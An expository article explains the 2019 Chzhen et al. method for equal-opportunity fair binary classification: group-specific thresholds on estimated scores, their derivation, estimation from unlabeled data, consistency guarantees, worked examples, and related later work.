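# Fair Binary Classification with Labeled and Unlabeled Data: The 2019 Method of Chzhen, Denis, Hebiri, Oneto and Pontil

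## Equal opportunity and the most accurate classifier that satisfies it

Fair binary classification uses machine learning to make yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or admit a student, while meeting some condition of equal treatment between groups. A classifier is a rule that makes such a decision from a person's data. A classifier built only for accuracy may reject qualified people at a higher rate in one group than in another. Evgenii Chzhen, Christophe Denis, Mohamed Hebiri, Luca Oneto and Massimiliano Pontil proposed a way to close that gap in *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification* (NeurIPS 2019). Their method uses labeled data (past cases with known outcomes) to learn how likely each person is to be qualified, then uses unlabeled data to set a separate acceptance threshold for each group. The method is based on a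 theorem that gives the form of the most accurate fair classifier.

Methods for fair classification work at different stages. Some clean up the representation of the data, then run an ordinary learning algorithm on it. Others build fairness into training, for instance by minimizing error subject to a fairness constraint, as Oneto and Pontil had done with other co-authors in 2018. The 2019 method uses post-processing, which changes how a trained model's scores become decisions.

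### The setting

The paper's example is a university that wants to award scholarships based on applicants' curricula without making unfair use of their gender or race. Three random variables describe an applicant. X is a vector of features, such as grades. S is the sensitive attribute, which marks group membership and is either 0 or 1. Y is the label, which is 1 if the applicant should get the scholarship and 0 otherwise. A classifier g takes the pair (x, s) and returns 0 or 1, so it uses group membership when making each decision.

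The risk of a classifier is the probability that its prediction is wrong, R(g) = P(g(X,S) ≠ Y). How low the risk can go depends on the regression function,

η(x,s) = P(Y=1 | X=x, S=s),

the true probability that an applicant with features x in group s has a positive label. Accepting someone with η = 0.7 is a mistake with probability 0.3, and rejecting the same person is a mistake with probability 0.7. The most accurate possible rule, the Bayes classifier, therefore accepts whenever η is at least 1/2, in both groups alike.

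That common threshold can still treat the groups unequally. The true positive rate of group s, P(g(X,S)=1 | S=s, Y=1), is the share of its positively labeled members whom the classifier accepts. Equal opportunity requires this rate to be the same in both groups. The absolute difference between the two groups' rates, called the difference of equal opportunity (DEO), measures how far a classifier is from meeting the requirement.

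Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced the definition in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), using the example that people who would pay back a loan should have an equal chance of getting one. They offered it as an alternative to demographic parity, which equalizes acceptance rates across groups whether or not the people accepted are qualified. They objected that demographic parity lets a lender pick qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. It also rules out the perfect predictor whenever the two groups differ in their share of positive labels, while equal opportunity always allows it.

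Equal opportunity is still a weak condition in some respects. It doesn't constrain how the classifier treats unqualified applicants; equalized odds, a stricter criterion from the same paper, also requires equal false positive rates. Equal opportunity also depends only on the joint statistics of prediction, label and group. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations in which these statistics are identical, but the best score uses group membership in one and a trait such as wealth, which predicts repayment and differs between the groups, in the other. Most people would judge the two situations differently, but no test based only on these statistics can distinguish them.

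Fairness in this sense is easy to achieve if accuracy does not matter, because a classifier that rejects everyone has a true positive rate of zero in both groups. The problem is to find the classifier with the lowest risk among those whose DEO is exactly zero.

### The optimal rule

Proposition 2.3 of the paper solves it. Under an assumption about η that comes up below, an optimal fair classifier accepts an applicant

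- in group 1 when η(x,1) ≥ 1 / (2 − θ/P(Y=1,S=1)),
- in group 0 when η(x,0) ≥ 1 / (2 + θ/P(Y=1,S=0)),

where the threshold parameter θ is a single number whose value makes the two true positive rates equal. At θ = 0 both thresholds are 1/2 and the rule is the Bayes classifier. A positive θ raises the bar for group 1 and lowers it for group 0, and a negative θ does the reverse.

The thresholds move by different amounts. Each group's correction is θ divided by the probability that a random person is both qualified and in that group, so it is larger for the group with fewer qualified people. Accepting one more qualified person raises the true positive rate more in that group.

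The proof, which the authors give in full in an appendix to a later version of the paper, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), is a duality argument. It starts by adding the constraint to the risk with a multiplier θ, which may have either sign:

L(g,θ) = R(g) + θ·[TPR₁(g) − TPR₀(g)],

with TPR₁ and TPR₀ for the true positive rates in groups 1 and 0. For a fair classifier the bracket is zero, and L is simply the risk.

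Next comes some bookkeeping that makes L linear in g. Write E[ · | S=s] for an average over group s. A classifier errs by rejecting a qualified person or by accepting an unqualified one, and adding up the two cases gives

R(g) = P(Y=1) − Σₛ P(S=s)·E[(2η(X,s) − 1)·g(X,s) | S=s].

The true positive rate takes a similar form, because among people with a given x and s a fraction η(x,s) are qualified:

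TPRₛ(g) = E[η(X,s)·g(X,s) | S=s] / P(Y=1 | S=s).

Substitute both into L and collect what multiplies g. In group 1, accepting a person with features x adds to L an amount proportional to

1 − η(x,1)·(2 − θ/P(Y=1,S=1)),

and in group 0 an amount proportional to

1 − η(x,0)·(2 + θ/P(Y=1,S=0)).

No person's term depends on the decisions about other people, so for a fixed θ one can minimize L person by person, accepting someone exactly when the amount is zero or negative. This condition gives the two inequalities in the proposition.

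The multiplier θ still has to be chosen. Let g_θ be the classifier that minimizes L(g,θ), and let D(θ) = L(g_θ,θ). For every θ, D(θ) is a lower bound on the risk of any fair classifier. Maximizing D, which is concave, gives the best such bound. The slope of D at θ is TPR₁(g_θ) − TPR₀(g_θ). At the maximum this slope is zero, so the two true positive rates are equal and g_θ is fair.

Optimality then takes one line. If g is any fair classifier and θ is the maximizing value, R(g) = L(g,θ) ≥ L(g_θ,θ) = R(g_θ).

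The form of the correction depends on the fairness criterion. Under demographic parity, every accepted person counts equally toward the constraint, and the same calculation adds a constant to the threshold of 1/2. Under equal opportunity, only qualified people enter the true positive rate, so a person counts in proportion to η and the correction multiplies η instead.

### The assumption on η

The first of the two parts of Assumption 2.2 is that within each group the distribution of η has no atoms, meaning that no single value of η between 0 and 1 has positive probability. The proof uses this when it takes the slope of D. Suppose a third of group 1 shared the value η = 0.55. As the threshold passed 0.55, all of them would switch from accepted to rejected at once, and the group's true positive rate would jump, possibly past the value that matches group 0. There might then be no deterministic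 pair of thresholds that is both fair and optimal.

When the distribution of η has atoms, the usual fix is to accept people exactly at the threshold with some probability. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) proved that in a broader setting the optimal fair rule still thresholds η separately for each group, possibly with randomization at the thresholds. The no-atoms condition makes randomization unnecessary, and the consistency proof also uses it for the estimated scores.

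The assumption also requires η to be at least 1/2 with positive probability in each group. In the scholarship example, both groups contain some applicants who are more likely than not to deserve the award. This excludes a degenerate solution in which the rule rejects everyone in one group. If θ were so large that 2 − θ/P(Y=1,S=1) was zero or negative, the rule would reject all of group 1, and fairness would require a true positive rate of zero in group 0. But group 0's threshold would then be below 1/2, so some of its members would be above it and its true positive rate would be positive, a contradiction. The same argument with the groups exchanged rules out a very negative θ. It follows that |θ| ≤ 2, and the estimation procedure later searches for θ within this range.

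This condition is sufficient but not always necessary. For example, if two groups are equally large and η is uniform on [0, 1] in the first and on [0, 0.4] in the second, nobody in the second group reaches 1/2. But θ = 0.15 still equalizes the true positive rates, and the one-line optimality argument applies unchanged.

### A worked example

In an example with two groups of equal size, η is uniform on [0, 1] in group 1 and on [0, 0.8] in group 0. The shares of qualified people are then 0.5 and 0.4, so P(Y=1,S=1) = 0.25 and P(Y=1,S=0) = 0.20.

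With a threshold t, the true positive rate works out to 1 − t² in group 1 and 1 − t²/0.64 in group 0. The Bayes classifier, with t = 1/2 in both, accepts 75.0% of the qualified people in group 1 and 60.9% of those in group 0, a DEO of 0.141. For the two rates to agree, group 1's threshold must be 1.25 times group 0's. Putting in the formulas of Proposition 2.3,

1/(2 − 4θ) = 1.25/(2 + 5θ),

which gives θ = 0.05. The thresholds are 1/1.8 = 0.556 and 1/2.25 = 0.444, and the common true positive rate is 0.691.

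One could also equalize the rates by keeping the threshold for group 1 at 1/2 and lowering the threshold for group 0, or by keeping the threshold for group 0 at 1/2 and raising the one for group 1. Both alternatives reduce accuracy more.

| Rule | Threshold, group 1 | Threshold, group 0 | True positive rates (groups 1 and 0) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.750 and 0.609 | 0.2688 |
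| Optimal fair rule (θ = 0.05) | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0.691 and 0.691 | 0.2722 |
| Lower group 0 only | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.750 and 0.750 | 0.2750 |
| Raise group 1 only | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.609 and 0.609 | 0.2766 |
| Reject everyone | none | none | 0 and 0 | 0.4500 |

Satisfying equal opportunity lowers accuracy by about a third of a percentage point here. Moving a group's threshold slightly away from 1/2 loses little accuracy, because the people whose predictions change are almost equally likely to have either label. Larger moves lose progressively more, so splitting the adjustment between the groups loses less than moving one threshold alone. The multiplier θ measures how much the risk rises at the margin as DEO is reduced, and removing the last hundredth of DEO adds about 0.0005 to the risk.

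The optimal rule equalizes the groups partly by lowering the acceptance rate of qualified people in group 1, from 75.0% to 69.1%. Equal opportunity requires only that the two groups' rates match, whether by raising one or lowering the other, and the optimal rule uses the combination that gives the fewest total errors.

In this example, the fair rule also accepts the same share of each group overall, 44.4%, because group 0's distribution is a shrunken copy of group 1's. In general, a rule that satisfies equal opportunity does not satisfy demographic parity.

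### What was new in 2019

Chzhen and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, their formula for the optimal fair classifier was new. Two earlier papers had results close enough to it that the claim needs some checking.

Hardt, Price and Srebro had already proved that an optimal equal-opportunity predictor can be derived from η (which they call the "Bayes optimal regressor") and the protected attribute alone. They also described how to find the optimal predictor for any score. Their method uses each group's ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. If the curves are continuous, the best solution is a pair of deterministic thresholds, which can be found by a ternary search over the common true positive rate. They did not give an expression for the thresholds, or any formula relating one group's threshold to the other's.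 Chzhen and colleagues acknowledge the earlier result and point out this omission.

The case of Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, is less clear-cut. They did not impose exact fairness. They minimized a weighted combination of prediction error and a fairness measure, with a trade-off parameter λ that the user tunes. Their 2017 preprint, *The cost of fairness in classification*, contains a Proposition 4 for the equal-opportunity version, in which the optimal classifier accepts x when

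(1 − (λ/π)·(η_EO(x) − c̄))·η(x) > c.

Here π is P(Y=1), η_EO(x) is the probability that a qualified person with features x belongs to group 1, and c and c̄ are cost parameters for the prediction task and the fairness measure.

When the classifier can use the group as an input, η_EO is 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for members of group 0. Choosing c = 1/2 corresponds to ordinary error, and choosing c̄ = P(S=1 | Y=1) makes the fairness measure the plain difference of true positive rates. With these values, the rule reduces to the two group thresholds of Proposition 2.3, with θ = 2λ·c̄·(1 − c̄).

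Anyone who specialized the result in this way could therefore have obtained the functional form two years before the NeurIPS paper. Menon and Williamson did not give the equation for the parameter value at which the groups' true positive rates are equal, or prove that the resulting rule is the most accurate among exactly fair ones. They left the consistency of their plug-in estimators (rules that replace the unknown probabilities with estimates) to future work. The novelty claim holds for the complete solution under exact equal opportunity, but it would be too strong for the idea of group-specific thresholds or for the multiplicative correction alone. Chzhen and colleagues do cite Menon and Williamson among those who had discussed recalibrating the Bayes classifier.

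Later authors have divided the credit in different ways. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, say that Menon and Williamson characterized the optimal classifiers but gave no explicit form, which is correct if "explicit" includes the value of the multiplier. They credit Chzhen and colleagues' 2019 paper with the explicit form for demographic parity, and a 2021 paper by Schreuder and Chzhen with the one for equal opportunity. This looks like a mistake, since Proposition 2.3 in the 2019 paper is about equal opportunity.

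Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, attribute the threshold rule to a theorem of Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban and to a "Proposition 2.3" in an earlier work, which matches the 2019 result in number and content. They restate both parts of Assumption 2.2 and reach the same pair of equal-opportunity thresholds for a classifier whose DEO may be as large as a chosen tolerance. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, work with demographic parity and cite Menon and Williamson together with Zeng and colleagues for its threshold form. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the form to several sensitive attributes, where the optimal rule is again the Bayes classifier with a corrected threshold.

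## Estimating the thresholds from unlabeled data

The optimal rule can't be applied directly because it depends on three unknowns: the regression function η, the probabilities P(Y=1,S=s) and the threshold parameter θ. A plug-in method replaces them with estimates. Ordinary classification requires estimating only η, since the threshold is 1/2 in every population. Under equal opportunity, the optimal thresholds depend on the distribution of η in each group, so they must also be estimated. Chzhen and colleagues estimate them from unlabeled data. Three of the five authors had already used unlabeled data in a similar way for confidence sets, where a classifier returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single one.

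### The algorithm

The method uses two independent samples. The labeled sample has n records of features, group and label, and the unlabeled sample has N records of features and group only. In the scholarship example, the labeled sample could be past applicants whose later results the university knows, and the unlabeled sample could be everyone who has applied since.

1. Fit an estimate η̂ of the regression function on the labeled sample. Any learning method that outputs probabilities will do. The authors used logistic regression, support vector machines and random forests.
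2. Compute the score η̂(X,S) of every unlabeled record.
3. Estimate P(Y=1,S=s) for each group, by multiplying the group's average score by its share of the unlabeled sample.
4. For a candidate value of θ, put these estimates into the two thresholds of Proposition 2.3. This gives a classifier ĝ_θ. Compute its empirical unfairness, which for any classifier g is

   Δ̂(g) = | Ê₁[η̂·g] / Ê₁[η̂] − Ê₀[η̂·g] / Ê₀[η̂] |,

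   where Êₛ is the average over the unlabeled records in group s.
5. Search the interval [−2, 2] for the θ with the smallest empirical unfairness, and use the corresponding classifier for new applicants.

Steps 2 to 5 do not change η̂, so an organization that already has a scoring model can keep it and add only the thresholds.

### Why the second sample needs no labels

The true positive rate concerns people with positive labels, and the unlabeled sample does not show who they are. But it is enough to know how likely each person is to be one of them. The formula for this rate in the derivation of the optimal rule divides by P(Y=1 | S=s), which is simply the average of η in group s. Hence

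TPRₛ(g) = E[η(X,s)·g(X,s) | S=s] / E[η(X,s) | S=s].

Someone with η = 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a qualified person. The 0.7 always goes into the denominator, but goes into the numerator only if the classifier accepts the person. The empirical unfairness is the DEO in this form, with η̂ replacing η and sample averages replacing true averages.

The drawback is that the fairness check relies on the same scores as the decisions. If every score in a group is 10% too low, the error cancels in the ratio and the estimated true positive rate of any given classifier is still right, though the thresholds may reduce accuracy more than necessary. Errors that affect one part of a group more than another do not cancel. If η̂ is too low for the weaker-looking applicants in group 0, the estimated number of qualified people whom the rule rejects there is also too low, and the empirical unfairness can be close to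 zero while the DEO is not.

### An example with eight records

For example, an unlabeled sample might contain eight people, with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.25 in group 1 and 0.8, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.15 in group 0. The average scores are 0.6 and 0.5, and each group is half of the sample, so Step 3 gives P̂(Y=1,S=1) = 0.30 and P̂(Y=1,S=0) = 0.25. The thresholds are then 1/(2 − θ/0.30) for group 1 and 1/(2 + θ/0.25) for group 0.

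At θ = 0 the rule accepts three people in group 1, whose scores add up to 2.15 out of a total of 2.40, for an estimated true positive rate of 0.896. In group 0 it accepts two people, with 1.40 out of 2.00, for a rate of 0.700. The gap is 0.196. Changing θ has these effects:

| θ | Accepted in group 1 | Accepted in group 0 | Estimated true positive rates (groups 1 and 0) | Empirical unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
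| −0.10 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.896 and 0.400 | 0.496 |
| 0 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.55 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.896 and 0.700 | 0.196 |
| 0.055 | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.667 and 0.700 | 0.033 |
| 0.06 | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.45 | 0.667 and 0.925 | 0.258 |
| 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.45 | 0.375 and 0.925 | 0.550 |

The smallest gap, 0.033, occurs only for θ between about 0.0545 and 0.0556. Below that range the rule still accepts the person with score 0.55 in group 1, and above it the rule also accepts the person with score 0.45 in group 0. At θ = 0.055 the thresholds are 0.550 and 0.450, so the rule would reject a new applicant in group 1 with a score of 0.53 and accept one in group 0 with a score of 0.47.

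No value of θ brings the gap to zero. Group 1's possible rates are 0, 0.375, 0.667, 0.896 and 1, and group 0's are 0, 0.400, 0.700, 0.925 and 1, so they match only if the rule rejects everyone or accepts everyone. One reviewer of the NeurIPS submission by Chzhen and colleagues complained that the method should be exactly fair at least on the sample, but deterministic thresholds cannot always achieve this except in such trivial ways. Randomization would close the gap here, since accepting the person with score 0.55 about 15% of the time raises group 1's rate to 0.700. In a large sample the leftover gap matters little, as long as few people share the same score. With 1,000 people per group and an average score of 0.5, one person moves a group's rate by at most 0.002.

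Two other pairs of rates in the example, 0.375 with 0.400 and 0.896 with 0.925, are closer together than 0.667 and 0.700, but no θ produces either pair. The first would require higher thresholds in both groups, whereas changing θ raises one threshold and lowers the other. The second would require θ to be both at most 0.0545 and at least 0.0556. The search covers only threshold pairs of the form that Proposition 2.3 shows to be optimal, so it can miss a pair that is slightly fairer on the sample.

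Chzhen and colleagues call the search a simple univariate problem and leave the choice of method open. A coarse grid can miss the best θ. In the example, a grid with steps of 0.01 would try 0.05 and 0.06, miss the narrow range between them, and return a gap of 0.196, no better than the uncorrected rule. Repeatedly halving the search interval is safer. As θ rises, group 1's rate can only fall and group 0's can only rise, so the signed difference between the rates changes sign at most once. Halving finds that point, and the best θ lies just to one side of it. In the example, the difference jumps from +0.196 to −0.033 at θ = 0.0545, so the smallest possible gap is 0.033.

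### How much the unlabeled data helps

Standard fairness benchmarks come without an extra unlabeled sample. Chzhen and colleagues suggest either splitting the labeled data and ignoring the labels in one part, or using the same records for both steps. They reused the records in their main experiments because the datasets are small and splitting them would have weakened the model. They argue informally that this is justified because the first step estimates the distribution of the label given features and group, while the second estimates the distribution of features and group. Their theory does not cover this reuse, since it assumes that η̂ is independent of the unlabeled sample. A flexible model such as a random forest tends to give more extreme scores to its own training records than to new ones, so thresholds set on those records could be wrong for new applicants.

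One reviewer had also asked for experiments that vary N. The published paper has one, on COMPAS (data on criminal defendants, used to predict reoffending) and Adult (census records, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year). Chzhen and colleagues trained a random forest on a labeled random tenth of each dataset and increased the unlabeled sample from nothing to eight tenths of the data. The table gives averages over 30 repetitions of the whole procedure. The standard deviations are 0.02 or 0.03 for accuracy and 0.01 or 0.02 for the DEO.

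| Unlabeled share | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS DEO | Adult accuracy | Adult DEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labeled records reused) | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| 1/10 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| 2/10 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| 4/10 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 8/10 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

Chzhen et al. interpret this as evidence that unlabeled data are important, and they expect larger gains where a real unlabeled sample exists. The trend is in the right direction on both datasets but modest. Nothing changes up to 2/10, and the total gains are about the size of the standard deviations, so noise could easily hide the benefit in any single run. The averages vary less than single runs, but the 30 repetitions redraw from the same records and are not independent evidence.

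The first two rows are the same to two decimals, so reusing the labeled records was not visibly worse than using a fresh sample of the same size. The rise in accuracy is harder to explain, but it must come from better thresholds or from the choice of the forest's settings, which also depended on the DEO, because the unlabeled records are not used to fit the forest. Labels matter more for accuracy than unlabeled records do. In the main experiments, where the whole training set had labels, the same method reached an accuracy of 0.76 on COMPAS and 0.85 on Adult.

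### Deciding without the group

A rule with a separate threshold for each group has to know each applicant's group, and in some settings this is not allowed. Appendix E of the paper by Chzhen and colleagues therefore proposes a group-blind classifier, which sees only the features x when it decides. Write η(x) for P(Y=1 | X=x), the probability of a positive label without knowledge of the group. The proposed rule accepts x when

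1 ≤ 2η(x) + θ·( η(x,0)/E[η(X,0)] − η(x,1)/E[η(X,1)] ),

where both averages run over the whole population. The labeled sample still has to record the group, so that the learner can estimate η(x,0) and η(x,1). The unlabeled sample needs only features. As before, θ is the value that brings the two estimated true positive rates closest together.

The derivation of this rule contains an error. It needs the true positive rate of group 1, which is a ratio of two averages over the members of group 1. In the appendix, the averages run over everybody:

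TPR₁(g) = E[η(X,1)·g(X)] / E[η(X,1)].

This is correct if the features have the same distribution in both groups. Otherwise, it describes a hypothetical group 1 whose features are distributed as in the whole population. The appendix treats group 0 the same way.

A small example shows how far off the result can be. Suppose the two groups are the same size and the only feature takes the values a and b. In group 1, 90% of people have a, compared with 10% in group 0. In both groups, people with a are qualified with probability 0.8 and people with b with probability 0.4. The classifier accepts everyone with a and nobody with b.

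| | Group 1 | Group 0 | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Qualified, with a | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| Qualified, with b | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| True positive rate | 0.72/0.76 = 0.947 | 0.08/0.44 = 0.182 | 0.40/0.60 = 0.667 |

The true rates are 0.947 and 0.182, so the DEO is 0.766. The appendix's formula uses the last column for both groups, so it gives 0.667 for each and a gap of zero. Neither adjusting θ nor adding data would fix this. Since η(x,0) and η(x,1) are equal here, the bracket in the proposed rule is zero for every x, and the rule is the Bayes classifier for any θ.

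The repair is to weight each person by the probability of belonging to the group in question:

TPRₛ(g) = E[P(S=s | X)·η(X,s)·g(X)] / E[P(S=s | X)·η(X,s)].

In the example, P(S=1 | X=a) is 0.9 and P(S=1 | X=b) is 0.1. For group 1 the formula gives 0.36/0.38 = 0.947, as it should. Repeating the duality argument with these weights leads to a rule that accepts x when

1 ≤ 2η(x) + θ·( γ₀(x) − γ₁(x) ), with γₛ(x) = P(S=s | X=x)·η(x,s) / P(Y=1,S=s).

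For any θ between about 0.131 and 0.392, this rule accepts everyone in the example. No fair group-blind classifier can do better here, because the true positive rates are equal only if people with a and people with b have the same chance of acceptance. The rule's risk is 0.40, compared with 0.30 for the Bayes classifier. A fair rule that uses the group and randomizes could lower the risk to 0.384 by accepting everyone with a and about 94% of the people with b in group 0.

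The error does not affect the main method, whose averages run within each group. The appendix's point about unlabeled data also still holds, because the labeled sample records the group and the learner can estimate P(S=s | X=x) from it. The group-blind version reduced the DEO in the paper's benchmark tests, which measure the DEO on held-out labels and so do not depend on the derivation. But the paper does not prove that this version is consistent, and the example shows that the rule as printed is not consistent in general.

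### Group membership probabilities and more than two groups

Later work on group-blind classification includes the missing factor. In *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024), the learner fits a predictor of the group from the features whenever the classifier can't see the group. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) describes the group-blind correction for equal opportunity as a prediction of the group, where the sign gives the predicted group and the size reflects how confident the prediction is.

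The closest comparison is with *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, whose optimal rule corrects the threshold for each person by a weighted sum of the quantities

P(Y=y, S=m | X=x) / P(Y=y, S=m).

For equal opportunity, only the terms with y = 1 remain, and these are the γ's of the repaired rule. With two groups, exact fairness and ordinary error, the weights on the two terms are equal and opposite. Writing the weight on group 1's term as θ/2 turns the 2025 rule into exactly the repaired one. The 2025 rule's proof uses the correct identity for the true positive rate, which weights each person in proportion to γ.

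The 2025 paper also answers a question from the NeurIPS reviews, where a reviewer of Chzhen and colleagues could not see how to extend the method beyond two groups. It combines several sensitive attributes into one variable with M values, so that race and gender with two categories each give four groups. It then compares each group's true positive rate with that of the whole population and allows a difference of up to a chosen tolerance. When the classifier can see the group, the rule for equal opportunity again reduces to one threshold per group,

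1 / (2 − θₛ/P(Y=1,S=s)),

where the numbers θₛ add up to zero. With two groups they are θ and −θ, as in Proposition 2.3. With M groups there are M − 1 free numbers to find, so a search along a single line is no longer enough. The 2025 experiments used a grid search, and the paper mentions solving a dual optimization problem as a more precise alternative.

Fairness across combined groups is stricter than fairness for each attribute separately. A classifier can treat men and women alike, and two racial groups alike, while disadvantaging the women of one race. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* covers the weaker requirement as well, using a separate set of multipliers for each attribute. It also covers equal false positive rates and equal error rates. On the Adult dataset, its methods reduced the disparity in false positive rates from 0.058 to below 0.01, while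 accuracy fell from 0.872 to about 0.861.

In tests on Adult and COMPAS with two and four groups, the 2025 methods usually traded off accuracy and fairness better than two existing methods, especially when the classifier could not see the group. Hiding the group reduced performance more on COMPAS, which has 5,278 records, than on the larger Adult dataset. The authors suggest that the smaller sample made it harder to estimate the joint probabilities of group and label, which have to be predicted from the features alone when the group is hidden.

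## Why fairness and accuracy are guaranteed in the limit

The algorithm's thresholds are estimates. On a finite sample, the resulting classifier ĝ will usually be somewhat unfair, and its risk will differ from that of the optimal fair rule. Chzhen and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.5 that the method is consistent. As n and N both go to infinity,

E[DEO(ĝ)] → 0 and lim E[R(ĝ)] ≤ R(g\*),

where g\* is the optimal fair classifier of Proposition 2.3 and the expectations run over the random draw of both samples.

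The second part is an inequality because g\* is the most accurate only among fair classifiers, so a slightly unfair classifier can have a lower risk.

This advantage disappears as the DEO shrinks. By the duality argument, g\* minimizes R(g) + θ\*·[TPR₁(g) − TPR₀(g)] over all classifiers, fair or not, where θ\* is the optimal value of θ. Therefore

R(g) ≥ R(g\*) − |θ\*|·DEO(g) for every g.

Since the expected DEO of ĝ goes to zero, the two parts of the theorem imply that its expected risk converges to R(g\*).

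Later papers include this trade-off in the performance measure. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) adds a multiple of the excess disparity to the excess risk over the fair optimum. The sum, called the fairness-aware excess risk, is never negative. *Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification* (2025) uses the same measure for the same reason.

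### Conditions on the estimated scores

Besides Assumption 2.2, which concerns η, the theorem needs three properties of the estimate η̂.

The average absolute error of η̂ must go to zero in each group as the labeled sample grows. Chzhen and colleagues consider this the most demanding condition. Nearest-neighbor and local polynomial estimators meet it when η is smooth enough, regularized logistic regression meets it when η has the assumed form, and some kinds of random forest meet it in various settings.

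The average score in each group must also stay above some number c, which may go to zero as long as c√N goes to infinity. The average score is the denominator of the estimated true positive rate, so a value near zero would magnify sampling errors. Raising all scores below c to c, with c = N^(−1/4) for example, ensures that the condition holds. This changes no score by more than c, so the average error still goes to zero.

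Finally, the scores must have no atoms, so the paper adds a small perturbation that shrinks to zero. The perturbation has to come after the floor, because the floor gives everyone who scored below c the same score, which creates an atom.

One reviewer of the NeurIPS submission by Chzhen and colleagues found the no-atoms assumption on η hard to accept, because real features often take only finitely many values. If a record holds only age in years, sex and number of prior offenses, many people share the same record and therefore the same η. In the published paper, Chzhen and colleagues reply that many distributions satisfy the condition and that related work had already used it. The perturbation changes η̂ but leaves the atoms of η in place. It may not even remove the atoms of η̂, because they suggest deterministic noise, and a deterministic function of finitely many records still has finitely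 many values.

Random noise removes the atoms of η̂. In *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021), Denis, Elie and colleagues break ties at random by adding a separate random number, at most 0.00001 in their experiments, to each score. Denis and Hebiri worked on both this paper and the 2019 one.

The reviewer correctly guessed that the assumption on η could be dropped, though with messier results. Zeng and colleagues allow atoms at the threshold by treating scores within a small distance of it as ties and accepting those people with a suitable probability. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, replace continuity with the requirement that at least one classifier satisfies the fairness constraint exactly. A classifier that gives everyone the same label always does. Their optimal rule may randomize between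 tied labels, covers equal opportunity with any positive tolerance, and does not use group membership to make decisions. They also prove generalization bounds for a plug-in version.

### The fairness proof

The DEO of ĝ depends on η and on the distribution of the features in each group, both of which are unknown. The proof replaces them with their estimates one at a time and accounts for the resulting error.

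If eₛ is the average absolute error of η̂ in group s, then replacing η with η̂ changes the group's true positive rate by at most 2eₛ/P(Y=1 | S=s). The factor of 2 appears because the error enters both the numerator and the denominator of the rate.

The next step replaces true averages with averages over the unlabeled sample. The algorithm chose θ using this same sample, and a rule that performs best on a sample tends to perform better there than it does in general. The proof therefore bounds the sampling error for all possible thresholds at once, whereas the law of large numbers would be enough for a rule fixed in advance. Within a group, the candidate rules differ only in a single cutoff on the score, so even the largest error over all cutoffs is of order 1/√N, the same order as for one average.

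Together, the two replacements give, for ĝ,

DEO(ĝ) ≤ Δ̂(ĝ) + 2e₁/P(Y=1 | S=1) + 2e₀/P(Y=1 | S=0) + sampling error,

where Δ̂ is the empirical unfairness that the algorithm minimizes.

It remains to show that Δ̂(ĝ) is small. Suppose we could compute each group's true positive rate from η̂ and the true distribution of the features. At θ = −2 the rule rejects all of group 0, and at θ = 2 it rejects all of group 1. Because η̂ is assumed to have no atoms, group 0's rate rises continuously and group 1's falls continuously as θ increases from −2 to 2, so the rates are equal at some θ′. On the unlabeled sample, the rates at θ′ differ only by sampling error. The algorithm picks the θ with the smallest gap on that sample, so its gap is no larger than the one at θ′.

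In Appendix C.1, Chzhen and colleagues combine these steps into

E[DEO(ĝ)] ≤ 2e₁/P(Y=1 | S=1) + 2e₀/P(Y=1 | S=0) + (C/√N)·E[1/min(m₁, m₀)],

where e₁ and e₀ are now also averages over the draw of the labeled sample, and C depends only on the sizes of the groups. The first two terms depend on n alone. The third shrinks as N grows, and η̂ affects it only through the average scores. The floor keeps it below C/(c√N), which goes to zero.

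The bound is useful for proving convergence but too loose to certify a particular classifier. In the worked example, the shares of qualified people are 0.5 and 0.4. If the scores are off by 0.05 on average in both groups, the first two terms of the bound alone add up to 0.45, while the uncorrected Bayes classifier has a DEO of 0.141.

The independence of η̂ from the unlabeled sample also matters in practice. When Denis and colleagues trained random forests on synthetic data and set the correction on the same training records, the "fair" classifier could be less fair than the uncorrected one. This is a good reason to split the data when there is enough of it, even though reusing the training data did no visible harm on COMPAS and Adult.

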